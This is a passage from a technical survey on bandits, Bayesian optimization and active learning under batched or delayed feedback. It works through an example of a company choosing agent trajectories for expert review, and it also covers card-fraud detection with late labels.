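Suppose the learner needs s rounds to recognize a bad arm but doesn't know s. If each batch ends b times as late as the one before, the learner recognizes it after at most b × s rounds, so batching multiplies the loss by no more than b. With M batches over T rounds, b is T^(1/M). For the company, three batches would end after 13, 159 and 2,000 trajectories, each about 12.6 times the last. Reducing b to 2 takes 11 batches. To keep b constant as T grows, the number of batches must grow like log T. This is close to the minimum, because Gao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can match the best gap-dependent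 rate with fewer than order log T / log log T batches.

*Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) notes that BaSE needs one batching strategy to protect against the worst gaps and another to keep the loss low when the gaps are clear. The company would therefore have to choose between these goals before it starts.

Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, used adaptive batch sizes to improve the gap-dependent guarantee. Their algorithm fixes how often to play each remaining arm in a batch, instead of fixing the batch's total length. When an arm drops out, the next batch becomes shorter, and the learner sees its verdicts sooner. The regret is at most

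9 × T^(1/M) × ln(2KTM) × (1/Δ₂ + … + 1/Δ_K)

Gao and colleagues' bound for a fixed grid replaces the sum with K divided by the smallest gap and adds a factor of log K. In the example, the sum is 18.3 and the fraction is 40. The fraction can be as much as K times the sum when one arm is close to the best and the rest are far behind. For three batches and 2,000 rounds, the improved bound is still about 22,000, so it is useful only for showing how regret grows. Adapting the batch sizes improves how regret depends on the gaps but does not remove the need for roughly log T batches.

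A result by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, appears to contradict this. For two arms, they achieve the best possible long-run regret with a number of batches that does not grow with T. Their basic algorithm has four stages:

1. Play both arms equally often.
2. Play the leader for a long time, but stop well before the horizon.
3. Play only the other arm until its average is clearly above or below the leader's.
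4. Play the better of the two for the rest of the project.

The second stage adds little regret if the leader is the better arm, and it gives the learner a very precise estimate of the leader's average. In the third stage, almost all the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the other arm. Comparing an uncertain average with a known number takes about half as many verdicts as comparing two equally uncertain averages. Explore-then-commit algorithms with a single exploration stage have regret of about 4(ln T)/Δ when the gap is unknown and outcomes have a variance of 1. The double version lowers this to about 2(ln T)/Δ, the theoretical minimum.

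Both results are correct because they concern different limits. Jin and colleagues hold the gap fixed and let the horizon grow indefinitely, so even a slowly growing first stage eventually becomes long enough. The lower bound by Gao and colleagues applies to guarantees that cover all gaps at a given horizon. A company with 2,000 trajectories and unknown gaps is closer to the second case.

### Arms and tasks described by features

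The company can also use batches for its wider set of 36 configurations, described by n = 10 features. When the list of configurations is fixed, the algorithm of Esfandiari and colleagues chooses a mix of arms for each batch and drops weak arms much like the phased algorithm for linear bandits described earlier. With M batches, its regret is of order T^(1/M) × √(nT log(KT)), so it needs order log T batches to approach the rate possible without a batch limit.

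If the company chooses a configuration to suit each task, the options change from round to round. Bandit researchers call the description of a round's options its context. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, showed that order log log T batches are enough when contexts are random draws from a fixed distribution. Nobody knows which tasks will come next, so the learner needs a rule that assigns probabilities to the options in any task, rather than a fixed mix of arms. The rule is chosen so that the verdicts give accurate estimates on typical future tasks. Ruan and colleagues proved that a simple enough rule exists and that the learner can find it from a limited sample of tasks.

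The learner needs many more batches if an adversary picks the tasks. Han and others proved in 2020 that it then needs at least order √T. Ruan and colleagues found that a learner that sees each verdict immediately needs to change its rule only about n log T times. Over a long horizon, late verdicts are therefore the main obstacle, and changing the rule infrequently does little harm.

The theory by Ruan and colleagues requires about n³² rounds for n features, or 10³² rounds for ten features, according to Zhang, Ji and Zhou (2022) in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits*. Zhang, Ji and Zhou's own algorithm is simpler, and its guarantee holds whenever the number of rounds, T, is at least n. With ten features and 2,000 rounds, it needs five batches to reach regret of order √(nT), which is about 141.

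Zhang and colleagues also distinguish context-blind from context-aware learners. A context-blind learner must set its rule for a batch before it sees the tasks, as when a system works remotely and cannot send data back in time. A context-aware learner sees all the tasks in the batch first and lacks only the verdicts. A company with a list of upcoming tasks is context-aware. With three batches, the rates for the company are about 287 for a context-blind learner and 207 for a context-aware one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Knowing the tasks in advance helps most when there are few batches, because both rates approach √(nT) as batches are added.

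### Rounds needed to identify the best arm

In best-arm identification, the number of review rounds needed depends on the number of arms, not on T. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) studies the problem of finding the k most biased of K coins. It shows that about log* K rounds are necessary and sufficient to match the worst-case total number of tosses needed with full adaptivity. The function log* counts how many times one must take the logarithm before the result is 1 or less. In base 2, it is 2 for four arms, 4 for 36, and at most 5 for any realistic number of arms. So few rounds are enough because each one can eliminate most of the remaining arms, which leaves many more tosses for each survivor.

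### Where a few batches are too few

The log log T result assumes that acceptance rates stay the same. Batching does worse when outcomes can change arbitrarily. Esfandiari and colleagues showed that if the learner fixes the sizes of its M batches in advance, the best achievable regret in that case is of order √(T(K + T/M)), up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm for delayed feedback achieves this by treating each batch as a delay of T/M rounds. To bring the regret down to the usual √(KT), the company would need about T/K batches, or 500 batches of four trajectories each.

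Even one change in reviewers' standards can cause losses. In another construction, reviewers reject everything from two arms until a random round, then accept everything from one of them. The learner can't tell which arm has improved until the current batch ends. Its expected loss is at least T/(4M) acceptances, or 167 with three batches, and adapting the batch sizes does not lower this bound. A company that expects its reviewers' standards to change during the project therefore has reason to review more often than the theory for stable standards suggests.

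Using few batches can also worsen results when the difficulty of the problem is unknown. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, Jiang and Ma (2025) studied two arms whose expected outcomes vary smoothly with the context. The problem's difficulty depends on a margin parameter, which describes how often the two arms are almost equally good. When this parameter is low, many tasks are close calls. The best batch sizes also depend on it. The first batch should be short for an easy problem, because the learner can soon stop exploring, and longer for a hard one, which needs more evidence early on.

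With feedback after every round, a learner can adapt to an unknown margin without a worse rate of regret. Jiang and Ma proved that this is impossible with a fixed number of batches. Whatever algorithm the learner uses, its regret exceeds that of a learner that knows the margin by a factor of T raised to a positive power. For one context feature and expected outcomes that change at a bounded rate, their lower bound on that power is about 0.10 with three batches and 0.03 with five. Over 2,000 rounds, these powers correspond to factors of about 2.1 and 1.25, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap disappears, apart from logarithmic factors, once the number of batches exceeds a constant times log log T. The result therefore supports log log T as a rate of growth, but it is also a reason not to settle on two or three batches when the margin is unknown.

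A learner that uses few batches must also remember a lot between them. In *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the learner can carry only W bits of information from one round to the next. Over a long enough horizon, it needs at least order K/W batches to keep regret near √(KT), even if it adapts their sizes. To prove this, Huang and colleagues make a random half of the arms good and don't tell the learner which ones. To keep regret low, the learner must gather information on most of the arms, which takes order K bits, but only W bits can pass from one batch to the next. Their algorithm nearly matches the bound by comparing the current best arm with a small block of other arms at a time.

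The memory limit matters for systems whose arms number in the millions, as advertisements can. For each configuration, the company must store the number of verdicts and the number of acceptances. Each count is at most 2,000, so the two together take 22 bits, which comes to 88 bits for four configurations and fewer than 800 for 36.

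## Choosing new work while earlier evaluations are pending

Whether it faces batches or late verdicts, the learner must choose several trajectories without knowing how the others will turn out. It can play four arms in turn while it waits, but it can't do this with thousands. If an agent has three numerical settings, such as limits on its steps, running time and spending, ten values of each already make 1,000 combinations. The company will never try most of them, so it has to predict their quality from results on similar ones.

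### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization searches for the best of many related options when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. Engineers use it to tune machine-learning models, and chemists use it to design molecules. The learner fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to score every option, evaluates the highest-scoring option and refits the model. Researchers call the scoring rule an acquisition function.

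The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown mean outcomes of all the options as jointly normal random variables. It predicts a mean and a variance for each option, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly any two options are correlated. Options with similar settings have a high correlation, so a result on one changes the prediction for the other. If the learner evaluates option x₁ and observes the outcome y, the prediction for another option x becomes

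new mean = m(x) + c × (y − m(x₁)) / (v(x₁) + s²)

new variance = v(x) − c² / (v(x₁) + s²)

where m and v are the means and variances before the evaluation, c is the covariance between the two options, and s² is the noise variance, which measures how much verdicts on the same option differ by chance. The outcome y appears in the first formula but not in the second. The learner can therefore calculate how much uncertainty an evaluation will remove before the result arrives.

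Two scores are standard. The Gaussian-process version of UCB adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. Expected improvement is the average amount by which an option would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

### Near-copies of pending work

Suppose experts rate each trajectory on a numerical scale, with a noise variance of 0.25. The model predicts means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for three untried options, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with a variance of 1. The settings of x₁ and x₂ are almost the same, so their correlation is 0.9, while the correlation between x₁ and x₃ is 0.2. The learner adds a bonus of two standard deviations to each mean. The scores are then 2.6, 2.5 and 2.3, so it sends a trajectory from x₁ for review.

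As with separate arms, UCB repeats its choice until a verdict arrives, so the learner picks x₁ again. If the company forbids exact repeats, the learner picks x₂, which is nearly identical. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, tested both rules with batches of ten on random smooth functions with 1,000 options, and both did poorly over 100 runs.

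When verdicts are noisy, a repeat still teaches the learner something, but less than a first verdict on an untried option. After one verdict on x₁, a second would cut that option's variance from 0.20 to 0.11, while a first verdict on x₃ would cut its variance from 0.97 to 0.20.

### Filling in the missing result

The simplest remedies enter a made-up result for each pending evaluation and replace it when the real one arrives. Ginsbourger and others proposed two versions. The constant liar enters the same number for every pending evaluation, such as the lowest, average or highest result so far. The kriging believer enters the model's predicted mean (kriging is an older name for prediction with Gaussian processes). The table applies both to the example, assuming earlier results on unrelated options ranged from −1 to 2.

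| Treatment of x₁ while pending | Value entered | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | None | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.30 | x₁ |
| Constant liar, lowest result | −1 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 2.01 | x₃ |
| Constant liar, highest result | 2 | 2.61 | 2.69 | 2.49 | x₂ |
| Kriging believer | 0.6 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 2.27 | x₃ |

A high placeholder value for the pending result at x₁ makes the whole neighborhood look good and draws the learner back to it, while a low one drives the learner away even if x₁ is promising. The kriging believer avoids both errors but treats the model's prediction as an observed result.

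Snoek and others (2012) averaged over many guesses instead. The learner draws possible results for the pending evaluations from the model, computes every option's score under each draw and picks the option with the highest average. This is unnecessary for UCB, because Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) proved in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization* that the average over all possible results is exactly the kriging believer's score. For example, the score of x₂ would be 2.41 if the result for x₁ were one point above its prediction and 0.97 if it were one point below. The average is 1.69, as in the table, because the mean for x₂ changes linearly with the result for x₁ and the standard deviation doesn't depend on it. Averaging does change the score for expected improvement, which counts gains but not shortfalls.

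Some recent methods apply the same idea to several goals at once. *AP-BMM* (2025) searches for good trade-offs between capability and cost when merging language models. It fits its predictive model only to completed evaluations, but scores each candidate merge by what it is expected to add beyond the trade-offs that pending evaluations will probably cover.

### One step of GP-BUCB

Desautels and colleagues' algorithm, Gaussian Process Batch Upper Confidence Bound (GP-BUCB), uses the fact that the variance doesn't depend on the result. It keeps the means from the completed evaluations and updates the standard deviations as if the pending ones were already in. In the example, the means stay at 0.5 for x₂ and 0.3 for x₃, and the variances become

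x₂: 1 − 0.9² / (1 + 0.25) = 0.352, a standard deviation of 0.59

x₃: 1 − 0.2² / (1 + 0.25) = 0.968, a standard deviation of 0.98

With a bonus of two standard deviations, x₂ scores 1.69 and x₃ scores 2.27. The choice moves from x₂ to x₃.

These are the kriging believer's scores, to which GP-BUCB adds a correction for overconfidence. The confidence interval for x₂ has shrunk as if the learner had seen the verdict on x₁, but its center hasn't moved, so it may no longer contain the true value. GP-BUCB therefore multiplies the bonus by e^C, where C is the most information that the pending evaluations could provide beyond the completed ones. An evaluation of an option with variance v provides ½ ln(1 + v/s²). With one pending evaluation and a variance of 1, C is 0.80 and the bonus grows by a factor of about 2.2, the same factor by which the standard deviation of x₁ shrinks, from 1 to 0.45.

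The same factor appears in the guarantee. With high probability, regret is at most

e^C × √(b × T × α × γ) + 2

where α is the square of the bonus multiplier that the learner would use without delay, γ is the most information that T evaluations could provide, and b depends on the noise and is about 5 here. For many common kernels, γ grows slowly enough that the average regret per round falls toward zero. Pending evaluations thus multiply the regret bound by e^C. With three unrelated evaluations pending and no earlier data, the factor is already about 11, and without further measures it grows at least in proportion to the number pending.

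Desautels and colleagues control this factor with an initial exploration phase, in which the learner repeatedly picks the option with the largest variance and ignores the means. The learner needs no results to do this, so it can plan the phase in advance and run it in parallel. Afterwards, each pending evaluation can add little information. If the phase lowered every variance from 1 to 0.05, three pending evaluations would give a factor of at most 1.3 instead of 11. For a linear model, they prove that a long enough phase keeps the factor below about 2.1, however many evaluations are pending. The phase adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

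The phase has to be somewhat longer than the number of pending evaluations, so with 200 pending it would use a substantial share of the company's 2,000 rounds. The phase also requires the kernel to be known before the learner has any data.

In the experiments with random functions, GP-BUCB did worse than an algorithm that saw every result immediately, but only until the first batch of ten came back. It did better than the algorithm with immediate results on one real dataset, where the task was to choose among 116 pairs of electrodes for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats. The algorithm with immediate results found the best pair within 200 evaluations in 18 of 100 runs, while GP-BUCB and two other batch methods found it in about 40 percent. Desautels and colleagues attribute the difference to the first batch, which the batch methods had to spread widely because they had no results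 yet.

### Lowering the score near pending options

Local penalization, which González and others introduced for batches in 2016, doesn't change the model but lowers the scores of options close to pending ones. It assumes that the outcome can change by at most L per unit of distance between options. If a pending option is 1.4 points worse than the best possible outcome and L is 4 points per unit, the best option must be at least 0.35 units away, so evaluating anything within that radius would be wasteful. The learner can only predict the pending option's outcome, so the radius is uncertain. As *Combining Multi-Fidelity Modelling and Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2022) explains, González and others multiply each option's score by the probability that it lies outside the radius.

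Alvi, Ru and colleagues (2019), in *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation*, pointed out that this probability isn't zero at the pending option itself, so the learner can still pick it again. Their own factor rises in a straight line from 0 at the pending option to 1 at a distance of

(shortfall + g × standard deviation) / L

where the shortfall is the difference between the best result so far and the pending option's predicted mean, and g is a constant. With a shortfall of 1.4, a standard deviation of 1 and g = 1, the distance is 0.6. An option 0.15 units away keeps a quarter of its score. They also estimate L separately around each pending option, because a single steep region elsewhere would otherwise make every penalized zone too small. Multiplying scores is much cheaper than simulating results, which becomes slow with many pending evaluations.

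### Leaving the spread to chance

With a Gaussian process, Thompson sampling draws a whole function at random from the model and evaluates the option where that function is highest. As with separate arms, this randomness spreads the choices without any adjustment for pending work. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, analyzed this rule for several workers in parallel. They bounded the simple regret, which is the difference between the best option and the best one evaluated so far. After t evaluations, it is at most of order

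e^C × √(γ × ln t / t)

on average, where γ now refers to t evaluations. The factor e^C is the same as for GP-BUCB, and the same initial phase keeps it constant. Kandasamy and colleagues suspected that Thompson sampling didn't need the phase but had no proof, and they started their own experiments with randomly chosen options instead. They also tried shrinking the variance around pending options, as GP-BUCB does, and found that it made Thompson sampling no better and sometimes slightly worse.

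A proof came in August 2026. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, showed that a delay of d rounds adds to the regret of Thompson sampling instead of multiplying it, with no initial phase. For n numerical settings and a kernel that assumes very smooth outcomes, regret is at most of order

d × (ln d)^(n+1) + √(T × (ln T)^(2n+3))

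In earlier analyses of the same algorithm, the delay multiplied the regret bound by about √d. The new proof separates out the rounds in which the model's estimate for the chosen option still has a high variance, at least s²/d. There are at most about 6dγ + d such rounds, and the proof assumes the largest possible loss in each. In all other rounds, the missing verdicts would hardly have changed the variance, so the usual analysis applies.

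For the company, with one numerical setting and a delay of 200 rounds, the two terms are about 5,600 and 7,100. Each is larger than the number of rounds, so the result is informative only for much longer projects. In simulations with 1,000 options and delays of up to 32 rounds, regret depended only mildly on the delay, especially when the delay was four rounds or fewer.

The proof does not carry over to GP-BUCB, whose enlarged bonus already contains the delay. Takeno and Iwazaki warn that without the enlargement, GP-BUCB may not spread its choices enough. *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that combines UCB choices with purely exploratory ones in each batch, and claims a bound without the multiplying factor, but Takeno and Iwazaki found a step in the proof that appears unjustified.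 Sugiura and others published a randomized kriging believer in 2026 that also has a regret bound, though the batch size still multiplies it.

### Random delays and verdicts that never come

Most of these methods assume that every result arrives within a known time. Verma, Dai and Low (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, allow random delays and assign the lowest possible outcome to every pending evaluation. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this counts a pending verdict as a rejection, as Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues did for linear bandits. The learner again ignores verdicts that arrive after a window of w rounds.

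Assigning pending options a low value pushes the learner away from them more strongly than GP-BUCB does, because it lowers the mean as well as the standard deviation. If p is the probability that a verdict arrives within a window of length w, the regret of the UCB version is at most of order (γ√T + wγ)/p, apart from logarithmic factors. The window therefore adds a term proportional to its length, and verdicts that miss it increase the whole bound by a factor of 1/p. When every verdict arrives in time, the bound holds without an initial phase.

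Verma and colleagues tuned three kinds of machine-learning model with feedback delays that were either fixed at 10 rounds or random with a mean of 10. Their methods had lower regret than GP-BUCB, Thompson sampling and a UCB rule that ignored pending work, but Verma and colleagues give these results only as curves. In a separate test with a mean delay of 10 rounds, windows of 20 and 40 rounds did about equally well, and a very short window did badly.

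They also state that the bounds hold when the delay depends on the option, if p is taken as the lowest arrival probability of any option. This seems too strong, because unequal arrival probabilities can put the options in the wrong order, as with configurations A and B earlier. The method is safer when the window is long enough to catch nearly every verdict.

### Waiting for a full batch or refilling free slots

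The company can also choose when to send new work. In synchronous evaluation, it waits until all its reviewers have finished, then gives each a new file. In asynchronous evaluation, it gives a reviewer a new file as soon as that reviewer is free.

Suppose four reviewers take an average of five days per file, and their times follow an exponential distribution. If they all start together, the first review ends after 5/4 days on average, the next after a further 5/3, the third after another 5/2 and the last after another 5, so a full batch takes about 10.4 days. If the company gives each reviewer a new file as soon as they finish one, they complete an average of four files every five days. Over 100 working days, that makes about 80 reviews, compared with about 38 if the company waits for each batch to finish.

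Kandasamy and colleagues showed that the advantage of giving reviewers new work as they finish, rather than waiting for the whole batch, depends on how much review times vary. With exponential times, the advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of reviewers, and a batch of 20 would take about 18 days. If times are spread evenly between zero and ten days, four reviewers finish a batch in eight days, and assigning new work immediately can at most double the output. If every review takes the same time, it has no advantage.

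Refilling leaves the learner with less information, on average, for each choice. With four reviewers, three other results are always pending when the learner refills a slot. In a batch of four, the learner chooses the first file with no results pending and the fourth with three pending, for an average of 1.5.

Kandasamy and colleagues compared the two approaches by tuning an image classifier on four graphics processors for two hours. Training a network took 4 to 16 minutes, depending on its size. They ran each method nine times and then trained the best network it had found for longer.

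| Method | Free slots | Evaluations in two hours | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-BUCB | Wait for batch | 56–68 | 74.4% |
| Thompson sampling | Wait for batch | 56–68 | 77.2% |
| Random search | Refill | 93–105 | 76.1% |
| Expected improvement | Refill | 83–92 | About 80% |
| Thompson sampling | Refill | 80–88 | About 80% |

Random search with refilling did about as well as the two methods that waited, which suggests how much the extra evaluations were worth.

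Kandasamy and colleagues also compared methods by number of evaluations instead of hours. On a standard test function, Thompson sampling did best with one evaluation at a time, and waiting for full batches was marginally better than refilling. This comparison is relevant if the company has a fixed budget of reviews and no deadline. With a budget of 40 reviews, though, waiting would take about 104 days and refilling about 50. Alvi and colleagues found that, across a large set of test functions, refilling did at least as well as waiting per evaluation, and often better with local penalization, especially with many workers.

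If reviewers return rejections faster than acceptances, waiting for the whole batch avoids the timing bias discussed earlier. These experiments do not measure that benefit, because their evaluation times did not depend on noise in the result.

### Whether the remedies are needed

Riegler and colleagues argue that a learner need not take account of pending work when it refills slots one at a time, because every choice then follows a new result and the refitted model has a new highest score. Early in the search, a result can change the model's estimate of how quickly outcomes vary with the settings, which shifts the scores everywhere. Later, a result changes only nearby scores, but by then the learner should be searching a small area.

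Riegler and colleagues compared unadjusted UCB and expected improvement with the kriging believer, simulated results, local penalization and Thompson sampling. On standard test functions, with 20 runs each and random evaluation times, no specialized method beat both unadjusted rules. The same held with 20 workers fitting a simulation of planetary evolution, where near-copies of pending options should have been a serious problem. The unadjusted rules rarely chose options close to pending ones. When they did, the distances were similar to those between successive choices in a search with immediate results. Local penalization kept its choices farther apart and often explored too much to find the best option in time. Riegler and colleagues also proved a regret bound for unadjusted UCB that matches the one for Thompson sampling, including the factor e^C.

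The earlier evidence of failure comes from a different situation. Desautels and colleagues' naive rules chose ten options from one unchanged model, and Verma and colleagues note that UCB makes the same choice twice if no result arrives in between. Riegler and colleagues also used test functions without noise, so each result was more informative than a single expert's verdict would be.

If the company starts each trajectory just after a verdict comes in, ordinary UCB might be enough. But if it refits the model overnight and chooses all 20 of the day's trajectories in the morning, ordinary UCB will give them identical settings.

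## Active learning when labels arrive late

A bandit learner that sends near-copies of pending work for review still gets some accepted trajectories. An active learner requests labels only to improve a predictor, so it gains little from a label that repeats the information in a pending one. Suppose the company wants a model that predicts which trajectories experts will accept, and uses uncertainty sampling to choose 20 a day for review. At first the model is least certain about long database tasks, so the learner requests labels on those. A few verdicts might be enough to resolve that uncertainty, but none arrives for ten working days. Until then the model's uncertainty doesn't change, so the learner keeps requesting labels on the same kind of task, about 200 in all before the first verdict comes back.

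The learner's uncertainty estimate is out of date because it doesn't account for labels that have been requested but haven't arrived. With most classifiers, unlike Gaussian processes, how much a pending label will reduce uncertainty depends on what the label is, and an unexpected rejection can even increase uncertainty. The learner therefore has to guess the pending labels or choose requests that will be useful whatever those labels are.

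### Trading labels against rounds

Planning is easiest when the learner is looking for a single cutoff. Suppose every task has a difficulty score between 0 and 1, and experts accept all trajectories below some unknown cutoff and reject all those above it. The company wants to locate the cutoff to within 0.01. Finished trajectories are available at every difficulty, and each round of review takes ten working days, however many trajectories it includes.

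In binary search, the company requests one label at the midpoint of the remaining range and discards half of the range when the verdict arrives. Seven labels narrow the range to 1/128, or about 0.008. Each request depends on the previous verdict, so the search takes 70 working days.

The company could instead request nine labels at once, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the verdicts change from acceptance to rejection between 0.6 and 0.7, nine more labels from 0.61 to 0.69 locate the cutoff to within 0.01. This takes 18 labels and 20 working days. To finish in one round of ten working days, the company would need 99 labels, one at every hundredth.

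In general, m labels in a round divide the remaining range into m + 1 parts. A plan works if the product of the m + 1 values from all the rounds is at least 100.

| Rounds | Labels in each round | Total labels | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| 2 | 9, 9 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 30 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 40 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 in each | 7 | 70 |

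The second round saves 81 labels and the third saves only seven. Two rounds are therefore best if ten working days are worth more to the company than seven labels but less than 81.

Reaching an accuracy of ε in r equal rounds takes about r × (1/ε)^(1/r) labels. With ε = 0.0001 and a delay of 10 working days per round, binary search takes 14 labels and 140 working days, while two rounds take 198 labels and 20 working days. The number of rounds must grow like log(1/ε) to keep the number of labels within a constant factor of binary search, so the log log T batches that are enough for low regret in a bandit problem would be too few here.

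### What noise changes

Binary search cannot recover from a wrong verdict, because it discards the half of the range that contains the cutoff. If each verdict is wrong 10 percent of the time, all seven are right only 48 percent of the time. Requesting seven independent verdicts at each point and following the majority raises this to about 98 percent. The search then requires 49 labels but still takes 70 working days, since the company can send all seven requests for a point together.

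Spreading labels over many points also makes errors easier to spot. A single rejection at 0.2 with acceptances on both sides is probably a mistake. With one verdict at each of the 99 points and the same error rate, the cutoff that best fits the verdicts falls in the right interval 64 to 79 percent of the time, depending on how the company breaks ties.

Noise is a bigger problem when experts disagree most about the cases near the cutoff. Suppose tasks are rated from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), the chance of acceptance falls in a straight line from 100 percent to zero, and the company wants to find the point where it crosses 50 percent. For a task 0.01 away from that point, the chance is 51 or 49 percent, and a majority vote needs about 6,800 verdicts to identify the correct side 95 percent of the time. At 20 verdicts a day, collecting them would take 340 working days, so waiting another ten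 days would hardly matter.

### What theory guarantees

The number of rounds of label requests is a standard measure in active-learning theory. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) calls it round complexity. It ranges from one for a passive learner, which requests all its labels at the start, to one round per label for a fully active learner.

Two rounds of labeling can be enough to improve on passive learning in a broad range of problems. *Activized Learning* (2011) studies procedures that convert a passive learning algorithm into an active one that needs fewer labels. One such procedure uses a first batch of labels to rule out some of the possible classifiers, then requests a second batch only for cases on which the remaining classifiers disagree. This is similar to the plan with nine labels in each round, and it works for some families of classifiers. The procedure that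 works for every family of limited complexity uses three batches, and it is not known whether two would always be enough.

For larger numbers of batches, *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning* (Gentile, Wang and Zhang, 2022) analyzes a learner that starts with all the unlabeled cases and chooses each batch to be informative and diverse. For a given number of labels, its error matches the best known rates in standard settings and depends only mildly on the batch size.

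*Para-active learning* (2013) deals directly with delay, though the delay comes from computers working in parallel rather than from slow experts. In the algorithm it analyzes, the learner decides at random whether to request each label and corrects for the selection by importance weighting, as Exp3 does with late verdicts. The paper proves the same error bounds as without delay and finds no substantial increase in the number of labels as long as the delays are not too large.

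There appears to be much less theory for active learning with delayed labels than for bandits with delayed feedback. The active learning results cover batches and moderate delays. There seems to be no counterpart to the bandit bounds that depend on the number of outstanding verdicts, or to the bandit algorithms for verdicts that are lost or whose delay depends on the outcome.

### Streams with late labels

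Most of the practical work on late labels concerns data streams, in which cases arrive one at a time and the learner must decide immediately whether to request a label. A budget limits the share of cases it can label. The delay between a request and its label is called verification latency. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, distinguish three kinds:

- null latency, where the label arrives immediately
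- intermediate latency, where it arrives after a finite delay
- extreme latency, where it never arrives

Most stream methods assume null latency. The company's ten-day wait is intermediate.

Streams also change over time, so learners often train only on a sliding window of recent cases. A late label then has a shorter useful life, because the case has already aged by the time its label arrives. In 2021 Pham and others proposed judging a label by how useful it will be on arrival. Suppose the company trains on the last 500 rounds, or 25 working days, and is deciding at round 1,000 whether to request a verdict on a new trajectory. The verdict will arrive at round 1,200, when the window will cover rounds 700 to 1,200. Pham and others make two corrections before calculating the value of the request:

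1. Forgetting removes the labels from rounds 500 to 700, which will have left the window by then.
2. Simulation adds guesses for the labels that the learner has requested since round 800, which will have arrived by then.

They tried two ways of guessing the pending labels. In the first, the learner averages over three random draws of those labels, much as Snoek and others did with Gaussian processes. In the second, it enters each pending case once for every possible label, weighted by that label's probability, so a trajectory with a 70 percent chance of acceptance counts as 0.7 of an acceptance and 0.3 of a rejection.

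Pham and others tested this on 12 datasets, with a window of 500 cases, fixed delays of 50 to 300 cases, and budgets of 2, 8 and 32 percent. One existing method, probabilistic active learning, estimates how much a label would improve the classifier. It ranked best without delay, but with long delays it did worse than choosing cases at random. When old labels left the window, it kept requesting labels in one region until the first of them arrived, while its labels in other regions expired. With both corrections, it ranked first in the test with a delay of 200 cases and a budget of 8 percent. Pham and others report average ranks, which don't show how much accuracy improved. Their method also requires the arrival time of each label in advance.

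*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer, 2022) presents PRopagate, a method that estimates a pending label by a vote among the three most similar labeled cases in the window. A neighbor's vote counts for more if it arrived in the stream at about the same time as the pending case, so one neighbor close in time can outvote two more distant ones. The learner updates the classifier with these estimates before it decides whether to request a label for the next case.

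Castellani and colleagues used nine datasets of about 1,500 to 18,000 cases, with random delays, and ran each setting 50 times. Giving the earlier method the wrong expected delay lowered its accuracy by only 0.87 percent on average. PRopagate did better than the earlier method even when that method knew the expected delay, and the difference was statistically significant across all the experiments. On three datasets, labeling a quarter of the cases gave nearly the same accuracy as labeling all of them. The paper shows most of these gains only as curves.

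They also varied the budget over time. When the learner detects a change in the stream, it requests labels at four times the normal rate for 143 cases and then at half the normal rate for 857, which leaves the total unchanged. This improved accuracy considerably, and they report that labeling 5 percent of cases could then match labeling all of them. But the learner has to detect the change quickly. Detectors that monitor errors on labeled cases reacted late or not at all when labels were few and slow, so Castellani and colleagues used one that monitors the cases themselves. This suits their tests, where most of the changes came from corrupting the input data. It would not detect the company's reviewers becoming stricter, because the trajectories would look the same.

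### Card fraud: fast labels for a few cases

Card-fraud investigators work with both fast and slow labels. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modeled on an industrial partner's. Every day a classifier ranks the new transactions by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards to check for fraud. The study assumes they can check only 100 cards a day. The other labels come later, either when cardholders report fraud themselves or when a fixed period ends and the system counts every remaining transaction as genuine, including any frauds that nobody noticed.

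The investigators' labels are recent but cover only transactions that the classifier had already scored as risky. The late labels cover all transactions but may be out of date, and nearly all of them mark genuine transactions, since only about 0.2 percent of transactions are frauds. If a single classifier trains on both, the late labels outweigh the investigators' labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one classifier on 15 days of investigators' labels and another on eight days of late labels, and averaged their predicted probabilities of fraud.

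They tested this on more than 75 million online transactions, mostly with the late labels delayed by seven days. The table gives the average share of the 100 checked cards that were fraudulent. The last column, for 2014–2015, gives the chance that the classifier ranks a random fraud above a random genuine transaction.

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards, 2013 | Fraudulent cards, 2014–2015 | Correct ranking |
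|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, separate classifiers | 35% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, one classifier | 22% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 21% | 25% | 0.94 |
| All labels from the past week, without delay | 25% | 30% | 0.96 |

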